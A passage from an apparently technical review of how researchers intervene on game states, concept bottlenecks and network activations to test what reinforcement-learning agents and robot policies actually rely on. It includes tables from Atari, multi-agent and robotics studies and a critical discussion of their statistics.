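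Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents they had trained, using ToyBox to edit the game state. One was the well-known idea that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map of an ordinary frame. If the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when they shifted the whole wall sideways. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the wall left and strengthened when they shifted it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

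This is good evidence that the saliency map was not highlighting tunnels in general. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. For instance, an agent might aim only at tunnels on the right.

In the second test, Atrey and colleagues changed the score displayed in Amidar, which was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. They reset it to zero every so often, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Saliency on the score stayed much the same under all four changes, but the agent earned less reward, usually because it died earlier. The size of the loss depended on how the score was changed and was almost unrelated to the change in saliency.

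We can learn more about the policy from this experiment than from most measurements of reward. If the displayed score influences nothing else in the game, it can affect how long the agent survives only through the agent's moves, so the policy must have been sensitive to the score. Why it was sensitive is less clear. Atrey and colleagues single out the erratic scores as the harmful ones. This counts against one suggestion, that the agent used the score as a kind of clock to look up the next move in a memorised route, because a frozen score would disable a clock just as thoroughly.

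The third explanation was that the Amidar agent notices enemies when they come close. To test this, the researchers first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and measured how each enemy's saliency varied with its distance from the player. They then intervened by moving the enemies nearer or further away and measured the same relationship. A negative slope means closer enemies are more salient. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least that far from zero if saliency and distance were unrelated.

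| Enemy | Slope in ordinary play | p-value | Slope under intervention | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | 0.26 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.001 | 0.35 | 0.013 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | −0.008 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.008 | below 0.0001 | −0.011 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.13 | −0.033 | 0.47 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance and saliency are not correlated in ordinary play and that distance has at best a very weak effect. The table supports a more cautious conclusion. Enemies 3 and 4 show correlations in ordinary play, in opposite directions, although the p-values are too small because successive frames resemble one another. None of the slopes under intervention is distinguishable from zero, but most are larger than the slopes in ordinary play.

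The slopes estimated under intervention are imprecise. Their p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, compared with about 0.001 in ordinary play. For enemy 4, the results are compatible with any slope from about −0.08 to 0.06, which includes the slope of −0.008 from ordinary play. Moving the enemies made the effect identifiable, but the experiment produced too little data to tell a small effect from none.

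### Agents that look alike in ordinary play

In the T-maze experiment of Déletang and colleagues (2021), described in the previous section, agent A had learned to follow the floor type and agent B the pill, though the two looked alike in ordinary play. The published probabilities also give the size of the pill's effect on each agent:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left after do(pill = left) | 53.6% | 99.6% |
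| Goes left after do(pill = right) | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| Effect of the pill's position | 0.9 points | 99.2 points |

Agent A went left almost as often when the pill was on the right as when it was on the left, so its 53.6% is not a sign that it slightly preferred the side with the pill.

The results for the floor must contain a labelling error. In the experiment as described, sand went with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right, but the results table has agent A going left in 99.6% of runs when the researchers set the floor to grass. A would then have walked away from the pill in its own training mazes with grass, where it found the pill 98.7% of the time. Swapping the two labels removes the contradiction and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

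Another of their experiments tested where an agent keeps information. At the start of a corridor, a patch of grass or sand showed which way to turn at the end. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both turned the correct way at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory walked along the wall on the side where it would later turn, so its position stored the answer. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the agent with memory still turned correctly in 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory did so in 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other.

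The push leads to an off-policy state, because either agent could have crossed the corridor by itself. A third experiment moved a reward to places where one agent had never seen it. That agent had trained only with rewards in the southern quarter of a room, where it collected 98.6% of them. Its success rate was 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north, while an agent trained on the whole room stayed above 98% everywhere. Failure outside the training states can therefore be gradual, and testing only in the west would have made this agent look much better than testing only in the north.

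### One trained agent and the algorithm that produced it

Agents trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds may respond differently to the same intervention. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) measured how much their responses differ in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared ten agents for each of eight algorithms on each of three games, Space Invaders, Amidar and Breakout. They drew 30 states from a game played by an eleventh agent, applied dozens of interventions to each state, such as removing enemies or moving shields, and recorded which action each of the ten agents chose.

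Their measure of agreement is

R = 1 − D / log₂ 10

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all ten agents choose the same action and grows as their choices spread out. R is 1 for complete agreement. If five agents move left and five move right, D equals 1 and R is 1 − 1/3.32, or about 0.70. A value of 0.70 may therefore look like fairly good agreement when the agents are evenly split.

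The measure also counts randomness as disagreement. The procedure, as Avery and colleagues describe it, draws one action from each agent and compares the draws, so ten identical agents that each move left half the time would score about 0.72 on average. Comparisons between algorithms that produce random policies and those that produce deterministic ones are therefore not entirely fair.

After 10 million frames of Space Invaders, agents trained with DQN, the standard deep Q-network algorithm, scored well but chose different actions from one another. Agents trained with VQN, a simpler method, agreed with one another but played badly. Agreement was also high very early in training for some algorithms, because the untrained agents all repeated one default action.

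Agents trained with the same algorithm can agree on a frame from ordinary play but disagree once an experimenter changes it. In Space Invaders, average agreement fell after interventions for five of the eight algorithms and rose for the other three (VQN, a related method called VSARSA, and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN). Agreement in ordinary play is therefore not a reliable guide to agreement in other states.

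An experiment on one agent can establish only a limited amount about the algorithm that trained it. Write τᵢ for the effect of an intervention on agent i. A simulator makes τ₁ identifiable, and using more states and more random seeds during play makes the estimate of τ₁ more precise. A claim about the algorithm concerns how τ varies over all the agents the algorithm might produce, and a single agent is one draw from that distribution. One network is enough to support the claim "This network stands still when a segment is already full", but supporting "Deep Q-networks fail when a segment is already full" requires several networks, each trained separately. Likewise, someone who explains a self-driving car's stop by pointing to a stop sign cannot assume that the explanation will hold after the manufacturer retrains the car.

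*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of whether models' reasoning is faithful to how they choose actions, shows that a single training run can mislead. In three runs with the same reward objective, its measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant. A researcher with only the second run would have had good evidence for a negative effect in that model, but would have been wrong to attribute it to the training objective. With a different objective, the three values were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063.

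Retraining does not always change behaviour this much. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares robot-arm policies trained with different seeds on the same demonstrations. ACT policies differed between seeds no more than expected by chance, while SmolVLA policies differed mainly in whether the arm started to move at all. The number of agents a researcher needs therefore depends on the method under study, and finding that number takes at least a few training runs.

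Networks can differ even when their behaviour agrees perfectly. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks with different seeds to imitate the same expert. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to find networks whose behaviour was identical. The importance ranking of the input features still differed between some of these networks. The comparison covered all the behaviour relevant to the task, so longer recordings could not have distinguished them. However, the rankings come from small changes to the inputs, so they do not by themselves show how each network would act after a large change to a concept.

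### What newer agents do

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) have since run these tests on many more agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested six deep learning algorithms on altered versions of up to 17 Atari games. Most of the changes were meant to make the games easier, or at least no harder. To check this, the researchers had 128 people each learn one of 15 games and then play an altered version of it. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The agents' scores usually fell. The table gives scores before and after the changes for four of the algorithms.

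| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 |
| Amidar: player drawn as a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 666 → 529 |
| Amidar: enemies drawn as pigs | 867 → 480 | 1,052 → 1,313 | 1,215 → 1,122 | 666 → 70 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 |

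The Pong result strengthens the earlier finding that agents follow the opponent's paddle, because this time the paddle stays on the screen. It looks normal, but it stops following the ball for part of each rally. Three of the four algorithms went from winning comfortably to losing heavily against this opponent, which should have been easier to beat. IMPALA, which used a larger network, kept winning, and its small drop is within the margin of error.

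One algorithm's result may be a poor guide to another's, as the game Amidar shows. Redrawing the player as a paint roller badly hurt PPO but hardly affected i-DQN, a recent variant of DQN. When the enemies were redrawn as pigs, i-DQN was badly hurt and PPO hardly affected. Neither change alters the rules, so the differences must come from how the policies respond to the new images.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret because the change removes a source of points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her, and the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or reaching the joey. Removing the monkeys and their coconuts reduced PPO's score from 13,525 to 0. An agent that had earned its points by punching was bound to lose some, but a score of zero means that it also collected no fruit and never reached the joey, even though no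 monkeys were attacking it.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. As expected, changes of colour hardly affected these agents. They also coped better than image-based agents with changes to the gameplay, but most still lost a good deal of their score, so describing the screen with concepts does not ensure that the policy uses the right ones.

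In the most recent repetition on Atari games, *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 of the games so that researchers can edit the rules and the state directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, with three seeds each, and again found that scores fell under most modifications, including simplifications. They warn that some modifications are not fair tests of generalisation because they change the objective or the best policy. A fall in score after such a change still measures an effect on the outcome, but it does not show that the agent had learned the original game badly.

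Robots provide a test outside Atari. Vision-language-action models learn, largely by imitating demonstrations, to turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. By 2025, the best of them succeeded in over 90% of the simulated tasks in LIBERO, a standard benchmark. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that the performance of three such models nearly collapsed when the researchers moved the objects or slightly changed the task. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares one of the three, π0.5, with a newer model that reasons before it acts. Both had trained on LIBERO.

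| Change | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Task changed | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |

According to *RageVLA* (2026), models with results like those of π0.5 have learned to replay movements from their training. Rewording the instruction or restyling the objects does not change the correct movement, so these models still succeed, but they fail when the correct movement changes. The reasoning model is much better at adapting its movements, but it is worse at ignoring changes that should not matter.

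Overall success rates can hide the same weakness. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven things, including camera angle, lighting and object arrangement. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists total success rates on it from 15.6% for OpenVLA, a 2024 model, to 77.3% for its own model. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% in total but only 58.4% when the arrangement changes. OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 model, has a lower total of 69.6% but reaches 74.2% on changed arrangements. To find out whether a policy responds to where the objects are, a researcher needs the success rate on changed arrangements.

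Success after a rearrangement is still indirect evidence about what the policy uses. RageVLA allows a more direct test, because its policy receives object positions as a separate input. The researchers kept the objects in their original LIBERO layouts and changed only the positions they gave to the policy. The robot's behaviour changed, so the policy was using those positions and not just replaying a memorised movement.

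## Setting concepts inside the agent's own network

An experimenter can change a policy's inputs, as in the RageVLA test, or change a concept that the network has computed internally. Changing an internal concept does not require an editable game, so it also works on a physical robot. But the experimenter must first find where the network represents the concept.

### Concept bottleneck policies

Some policies have such a place by design. A concept bottleneck policy first describes its situation in terms that people can name, and then chooses an action from that description. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write it as

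π(s) = f(g(s))

The network g turns the observation, such as an image, into a short list of concept values. The network f receives only this list and chooses the action. During training, g learns to match concept labels supplied by a person or a program, and f learns to earn reward.

To overwrite a concept, the experimenter runs g to produce its list, replaces one entry and passes the result to f. The environment doesn't change. Ye and colleagues do this in DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. In their examples, changing only the entry for whether the door is open changes the agent's next action.

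Other designs let some information bypass the list. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) calls a policy "hard" if f receives only the concepts, and "soft" if f also receives a residual, a set of unlabelled numbers computed from the same observation. The experimenter can't correct the residual because nobody knows what its numbers should be. Zabounidis and colleagues train the residual to be uncorrelated with the concepts, but it can still carry information about the concepts. For example, if x is the ball's horizontal position relative to the centre, x² can be uncorrelated with x and still reveal the ball's distance from the centre.

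### What overwriting a concept identifies

Suppose we change entry i of the list from v to v′ and leave the other entries, c₋ᵢ, alone. In a hard policy, the effect on the probability of action a is

f(a | v′, c₋ᵢ) − f(a | v, c₋ᵢ)

This effect is identified because anyone who can run f can compute both terms. It is the effect of the concept variable on the action through the later layers. The effect of the real feature can differ, because a change in the game has to pass through g, may alter several entries at once, and in a soft policy can also reach the action through the residual.

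Suppose that f moves right exactly when the ball entry is "right", and that g gives the correct side in 90% of frames. Changing the entry from "left" to "right" has an effect of 1, but moving the ball from left to right raises the probability of moving right from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect of 0.8. Now suppose that the policy is soft and follows the entry in 30% of frames, and in the rest follows a residual number that always encodes the ball's true side. Changing the entry now has an effect of 0.3, while moving the ball has an effect of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.94. An entry's effect can therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of the feature it is named after.

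High accuracy in ordinary play does not rule out a large discrepancy. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is almost always level with the ball, so g could predict the ball's height very well from the paddle's position. Overwriting the "ball" entry would then change the action even though moving the ball alone would not. An experimenter who can edit the game can detect this by moving the ball and checking whether the entry changes.

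The meaning of an entry also depends on where the labels came from. In one version of DoorKey, Ye and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model. About 30% of these labels were wrong, as were 31% of the trained agent's concept predictions. The agent still earned 83% of the maximum reward. Overwriting one of its entries has a well-defined effect on its action, but the entry represents how GPT-4o would label the door rather than the door's actual state.

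### Combinations the later layers have never met

Suppose a bottleneck policy trains only on the recorded frames of the reduced Breakout, where the ball and the paddle are always on the same side. If g is accurate, f receives only the lists left–left and right–right, so positivity fails for the entries as it does for the objects. Overwriting the ball entry solves the identification problem, since f will return an action for right–left. But f was never trained on that list, so we may learn little from the action about how the agent uses the ball entry in ordinary play.

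Another problem with overwriting one entry is that the others stay as they were, so the list may describe a situation that cannot exist. A simulator guards against this, because when an experimenter moves the ball in a game, the game redraws the screen and updates every quantity that depends on the ball's position.

The concepts in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* show how easily this happens. For CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) turn four measurements into 12 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a velocity exceeds some threshold. Two of the measurements have two thresholds each and the other two have four. Two thresholds divide a line into three intervals and four divide it into five, so only 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 of the 4,096 possible lists of answers are consistent. In any consistent list, there are four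 to eight entries that would each cause a contradiction if flipped alone. For instance, flipping one entry could put the cart's position above the higher threshold but not above the lower one.

Raman and colleagues' Pong agent has 228 such concepts, which allow about 4 × 10⁶⁸ lists. In 200,000 steps of play by a trained policy, they found 1,951 different lists. They explain that the environment makes many combinations impossible and that the policy concentrates on a small part of the rest. A policy in training also encounters some lists that a trained one avoids, so 1,951 is not the number that f received in training, but even a million times as many would be a negligible share of the possible lists. The Pong concepts include both the ball's position and its offset from each paddle, so changing the position substantially without changing the offsets gives f a contradictory description.

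### Correcting some concepts but not others

In most experiments with bottleneck policies, the experimenter replaces wrong predictions with true values. The list describes the actual state if they correct every entry, but if they correct only some, f receives a mixture of true and predicted values, which may be a combination it has never received before.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested partial correction in a game of tag between two teams of two robots. One team tries to reach a goal, and the other defends it by tagging the attackers. The defenders' policy uses five concepts:

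- Range: whether an opponent is close enough to tag and in front of the robot.
- Strategy: whether the attackers are coming from the left, coming from the right or moving at random.
- Target: which opponent to pursue.
- Orientation: the angle to each opponent.
- Position: the distance to each opponent.

The policy trained only in simulation. The table gives the hard policy's win rate when a program overwrote the chosen concepts with their true values at every step.

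| Concepts corrected | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 84% | 95% |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 84% | 20% |
| All except Strategy | 81% | 60% |
| Orientation and Position | 78% | 80% |

The rise from 25% to 95% on real robots is far too large to be chance, even though Zabounidis and colleagues played only 20 games per condition. The mean squared error for Orientation was 3.48 on the robots, compared with 0.10 in simulation, so the first part of the network was predicting concepts inaccurately. The later part still worked well when it received correct concepts.

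In two simulation cases, correcting only some of the concepts gave a lower win rate than correcting none. Zabounidis and colleagues call this paradoxical, but the evidence for it is weak. The main simulation results rest on 100 games for each of two training runs. If the partial corrections were tested on as many games, the difference between 83% and 78% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so it could easily be chance. The drop from 25% to 20% on the robots, which amounts to one game in 20, could also easily be chance.

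On the robots, correcting four concepts surprisingly led to fewer wins (60%) than correcting only two of those four (80%). Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that correcting Range and Target without Strategy made the predictions of Strategy worse, which is possible because the corrections change how the robots move and therefore what they observe next. They also suggest that robots with only Orientation and Position corrected collided more often, which made other robots easier to tag. They did not test either explanation separately. The difference could also come from an unfamiliar mixture of true and predicted concepts, or from chance, since each condition had only 20 games.

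The soft policy won 10% of its games on the robots without corrections and none with them. It had only three concepts to correct: Range, Strategy and Target. The hard policy, which lacks the soft policy's residual, did no better with the same three corrections. The lack of correct angles and distances is therefore enough to explain the failure, and the experiment does not show how much harm the residual did.

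Zabounidis and colleagues also set concepts to fixed values, whether or not the values were true. With Range fixed at "yes", the robots tried to tag far more often, and with Strategy fixed at "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side. Fixing Range at "yes" when every opponent is far away contradicts the Position entry, but it still changed the behaviour in the way the concept's name suggests, so an unfamiliar combination of values need not produce strange behaviour.

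Ye and colleagues damaged accurate concept predictions. In the games with discrete concepts, they randomly changed each entry with probability 0.2. DoorKey has 12 concepts, so if every change gives a wrong value, the whole list is correct in 0.8¹², or about 7%, of steps. Reward fell sharply, then rose as they set more of the concepts back to their true values. This is good evidence that f depends on the concepts. It does not show why the damaged lists lowered reward, because a random change makes a list false and may also make it unfamiliar.

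To separate these explanations, an experimenter could replace the whole list with one recorded in a different state, and compare the effect with that of the same number of random errors. The replacement list would be wrong for the current state, but its combination of values would be familiar to the network. Raman and colleagues' tests leave the same question open. In CartPole, correcting a random half of the concepts raised reward by 7%, while correcting three-quarters raised it by 30%. The first gain may have been small because the mixture of corrected and uncorrected concepts was inconsistent, or because the corrected half left out an important concept.

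### Concepts that the network finds by itself

The concepts so far came with labels. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents learn 16 concept slots without labels and named 11 of them afterwards. To name them, the researchers measured how strongly each slot affected the network's reconstruction of each part of the observation and matched every part to a different slot. Every part therefore gets a slot, even if no slot represents it cleanly.

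Each slot has a number p between 0 and 1 that mixes two vectors, one for the concept's presence and one for its absence. Sun and colleagues fixed p at 0 or 1 in a battle between three allied units and five enemies in the video game StarCraft II. When they did not intervene, the allied team won every game. The table shows the team's win rate over 10 games per setting for six of the 11 named slots.

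| Slot and the name it received | p = 0 | p = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C9, enemy 3 | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| C11, the agent's own state | 0% | 60% | 60 points |
| C14, direction of movement | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| C2, enemy 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| C13, enemy 2 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| C6, teammate 2 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

Slot C2 shows why the choice of comparison matters. Changing p from 0 to 1 made a difference of one game in 10, which is no evidence of an effect. But the team won at most two games in 10 with C2 fixed at either value, so fixing it did great harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agents need the slot to vary with the situation. That is plausible, but another explanation is that holding a value constant for a whole battle gives the later layers combinations that never occurred in training. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.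 Replaying C2's values from a different battle would help distinguish them, because the slot would still vary but would no longer match the situation.

Setting p to 0 does not remove the concept either. The network computes both the presence vector and the absence vector from the agent's history, so the absence vector may still contain information about the enemy. Sun and colleagues support the name of C2 by showing that its activation fell when enemy 1 moved away and fell sharply when that enemy died. But this evidence comes from one battle in which much else was changing. Moving or removing enemy 1 in the game would be a better test.

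### Activations outside their usual range

Most networks have no concept layer, so the experimenter has to edit activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Grant and Han (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, find that common methods often push these numbers away from the values the network produces naturally. They call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that do not affect behaviour, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, which can change behaviour in ways that ordinary inputs never reveal.

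A small example shows both kinds. Suppose that a Pong agent has one internal number b for the ball's height and another, o, for the opponent's, each 1 for high and 0 for low. In training the two are always equal. The agent moves up if the following score is positive and down if it is negative:

score = b + o − 1 + w · max(0, b − o − 0.5)

In every training frame the last term is zero. The usual learning rule adjusts a weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so it never adjusts w, which stays at its random starting value. If an experimenter then sets b to 1 and o to 0, the first part of the score is zero and the last term is 0.5w, so the agent moves up if w is positive and down if it is negative. The result is identified, and repeating the experiment on the same network will confirm it. But it depends on a random number that has no influence on ordinary play, and another training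 run could produce the opposite result.

Setting b to 1.2 and o to 0.8 also creates values that never occur in training, but the score is still 1, as it is when both numbers are 1, so the divergence is harmless. How far an edit moves the activations therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the edit will mislead. Grant and Han adapt a training objective called the Counterfactual Latent loss, which keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. They report that this makes harmful divergences less likely while the interventions remain useful for interpretation.

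In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) proposes checks to make before any edit. The method starts from pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept, such as two versions of a message, one more respectful than the other. For a game-playing agent, a simulator could supply two frames that differ only in the ball's position. The researcher records the activations for both members of each pair, subtracts one set from the other, and looks for a few directions that account for most of the differences. These directions should stay the same when the researcher uses a different half of the pairs. Movement along them should track the intended concept and not also something irrelevant, such as message length. If the checks fail, the researcher reports that the network has no clean direction for the concept.

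Sood stresses that even when the checks succeed, the result is a local effect of the learned direction, not the effect of the human concept in the world. Passing the checks also does not guarantee positivity. The method changes the activations along the concept's directions and preserves everything at right angles to them. But the changed and preserved parts can still occur only in certain combinations, so the edit may produce a combination that has never occurred in the network.

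A stricter test is to let the network continue running from the edited state. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies this test to a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will develop. The model predicts the motion of two discs that can collide with each other and the walls. It chooses no actions, but some agents use such models to plan. Liu and Chen aimed to edit the model's 192 internal numbers so that it would predict what happens if one disc suddenly changes velocity.

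The researchers found four directions that captured enough of the internal difference between original and altered runs, and fitted a formula for how far to move along each. After a single edit, the model had to predict 12 further steps without new observations. They compared the predicted path with the true one and checked that the edit had not changed anything else at the start. They also replayed each predicted step in the real simulator to see whether it obeyed the laws of motion, and looked for overlapping discs or discs outside the walls. The physical check was lenient, since in runs without collisions its limit would allow discs 0.5 units wide to overlap by 0.2.

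A model passed only if at least 80% of its predictions met all the criteria, both in runs without collisions and in runs where the original motion included a collision. Of three newly trained models, two passed. The third reached 97% in the runs with collisions but only 71% in the others. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models, so success depended on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

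The controls mattered even more when Liu and Chen tried to change a disc's position. In all three models used for this test, the intended edit met the basic criteria for the prediction, but so did a random edit and no edit. The requested shifts were at most 0.2 units in an arena about 10 units wide, so an unchanged prediction was already close enough to pass. Without these comparisons, the researchers could have wrongly concluded that the intended edit controlled the position.

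It is unclear how far the velocity result extends to other networks, because half of the training examples for these models were runs with an altered velocity, the kind of change that the edits were meant to produce. Liu and Chen also trained models without altered runs and gave them observations in which both velocity components of a disc had changed. These models met the criteria in 88% of cases, compared with 96% for models trained on such changes, and their error at the end of the prediction was more than three times as large. But these models received the change as an ordinary observation, and Liu and Chen did not try the four-direction edit on them.

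## Whether interventions should come from distributions an agent could learn

An experimenter who can set any concept, in a game or inside a network, still has to choose the situations in which to set it. Tosch left open whether those situations must come from a distribution that an agent could learn. A concept's average effect depends on which situations the experimenter chooses, so two people can study the same agent without making mistakes and report different averages.

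### The intervention distribution

Divide the state into the concept of interest, with value c, and everything else, z. Changing the concept from c to c′ in situation z changes the probability of action a by π(a | c′, z) − π(a | c, z). The average effect is

effect(q) = Σ q(z) · [π(a | c′, z) − π(a | c, z)]

with the sum over z. Here q is the intervention distribution, the probability with which the experimenter uses each situation. (In the earlier calculations for the reduced Breakout, q stood for a single probability.) For effects on later reward, v takes the place of π.

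Suppose an agent in the reduced Breakout moves right whenever the ball or the paddle is on the right, and moves left only when both are on the left.

| Paddle | Move with the ball on the left | Move with the ball on the right | Effect on the probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | right | 1 |
| right | right | right | 0 |

If q puts the paddle on the left with probability w, the average effect is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w. An experimenter who takes paddle positions from the agent's own games, where the paddle is on the left 50% of the time, gets 0.5. One who uses the games of a player who stays on the left 90% of the time gets 0.9, and one who always starts with the paddle on the right gets 0. All three are right, and more runs will not make their answers agree, because each uses a different q. The ball's average effect on the agent is therefore undefined until someone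 specifies q.

The choice of distribution makes no difference if the effect is the same in every situation, as it is for an agent that only follows the ball. Otherwise, reporting the effect for each paddle position is more informative, because readers can then compute the average for whatever q they care about. This is impractical when z includes 108 bricks.

Although q in the formula is a distribution over situations, the agent has to act in two complete states, one with the old value of the concept and one with the new. Even when z comes from ordinary play, the second state may not occur in ordinary play. In the reduced Breakout, moving the ball always produces a combination that the recordings lack. An experimenter who wants to stay within some set of states therefore has to check both states in every pair.

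### Four sets of states to draw from

Four choices come up repeatedly in work on agents.

| Permitted states | Example | Question that the average answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own states | Breakout with the paddle a few pixels behind the ball | How does the concept affect the agent in ordinary play? |
| States that some policy reaches | Ball and paddle on opposite sides | What if the agent took over from another player? |
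| States that an agent could be trained to handle | An Amidar board with segments already filled in | Does the agent respond badly where a better-trained one would not? |
| All of concept space | A ball too low to save, beneath a wall with one brick missing from the middle of its top row | How does the policy respond to the concept anywhere in the game? |

No player can produce the wall in the last row, because the ball would have to pass through intact bricks to reach the missing one.

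The set of states an agent could handle overlaps with the set of reachable states, but neither contains the other. Choosing a set also doesn't determine how to weight the states in it. One experimenter might count every reachable state equally and another might weight each state by how often a beginner meets it, and their averages can differ as much as those in the paddle example.

### Two meanings of "could learn"

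Under Tosch's wording, a distribution that an agent could learn may be either one that the agent could come to produce by playing or one on which it could be trained to act well.

An agent can reach states from which no agent could succeed. A careless Breakout player often leaves the ball just above the bottom edge with the paddle on the far side, too far away to reach the ball in time. In other states, success depends on the agent's design. In the corridor experiment of Déletang and colleagues, a patch of floor at the start showed which way to turn at the end. An agent without memory can easily walk to the end along the middle of the corridor, but nothing it observes there indicates which turn is correct. If both turns are equally likely to be right, training cannot raise its success rate from that spot above one half. An agent with memory could do better, so what counts as learnable depends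 on which agents are considered.

An agent can also handle states that no agent can produce. No Amidar player starts with segments already filled in, but Witty and colleagues' benchmark agent learned to play well from such boards. Some of Weltevrede and colleagues' agents coped with new background colours, which no agent's actions can change.

The first reading also has a complication, because a distribution specifies how often each state occurs as well as which states occur. In Witty and colleagues' GridWorld, the agent moves one column to the right at every step, so a game that crosses the board includes exactly one step in each column. Each cell in the last column may be reachable under some policy, but no policy can produce a distribution with 90% of its weight in that column.

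Both readings also depend on what the designer may change. If the designer may start training games anywhere, an agent can produce any state in concept space because a game can begin there, so the first reading excludes no individual state. If the designer must keep the original starting positions, the first reading permits only states that some policy already reaches. A rule that interventions must be "learnable" therefore means very little unless it specifies the agents, training methods and starting positions.

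### The case for restricting interventions

One argument for limiting interventions to distributions an agent could learn is that its behaviour in states unlike those in training may be arbitrary. Weltevrede and colleagues warn that performance in unreachable states can be "arbitrarily bad", since nothing in training constrains it there. Atrey and colleagues raise a related concern about edited images that the game would never produce. An average over such states may mostly reflect the network's random initial weights.

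A second argument is that states an agent could reach are more useful for explaining its behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) wanted to show people how an agent would behave after deployment. They considered placing it in randomly chosen states, but objected that simple distributions, such as a uniform one, include many states it could never visit. Videos of the agent in those states would take up viewers' time and reveal little about what it will do in use.

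The third argument concerns when a failure should count against an agent. Tosch's example of a meaningful state is one where a reasonable observer would still expect a good player to do well. This seems to imply that a failure counts against an agent only where some agent could have succeeded, although Tosch does not say so explicitly. If an experimenter puts the ball out of reach and the agent misses, the miss reflects the state of the game rather than how well the agent plays.

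The argument about blame is sound for effects on outcomes but much weaker for effects on actions. Suppose the ball is too low for the agent to reach. The agent will miss it whatever it does, but if it still moves towards the ball, that is evidence that it follows the ball. If it stands still, that is evidence that it does not, at least when the ball is that low.

### The case against

The main objection is that restricting interventions can hide the shortcuts an experimenter is looking for. When two features always occur together, the experimenter needs a state that separates them to tell which one the policy uses. Sometimes the agent can reach such a state. On Weltevrede and colleagues' cross-shaped board, the agent can walk into another arm without changing the background colour, so reachable states are enough to reveal an agent that relies on colour. In the simplified Pong, reachable states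 are not enough, so a rule that permitted only those states would leave the effect of the opponent's height unidentifiable.

Deployment can also bring states that no policy could reach in training. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their own restriction to reachable states is "very limiting" for this reason. For example, a warehouse robot may meet a new type of shelf that did not exist in its training warehouse. An intervention that is impossible in the training environment may be the best available test of what will happen when the shelves change.

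The third objection is practical, since what an agent can learn depends on how it trains, and a failed attempt does not prove that success is impossible. On Weltevrede and colleagues' cross-shaped board, agents that began each training game with up to eight random moves usually coped with new colours, while agents whose training differed only in lacking those moves often did not. New colours would have looked hard to learn to anyone who tested only the second group.

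Their results on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate a new level for every episode, show that this question is hard to settle in larger environments. Each agent trained on 200 levels and then played new ones, with up to 200 steps of exploration at the start of a training game. The exploration made no clear difference in 11 games, seemed to help in three and may have hurt in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent was not good at exploring. If so, the lack of a clear difference in 11 games is weak evidence about what an agent could learn from better exploration. The failure of Witty and colleagues' benchmark for Amidar boards with fewer enemies is similarly uninformative, because an agent could certainly have earned more than it did.

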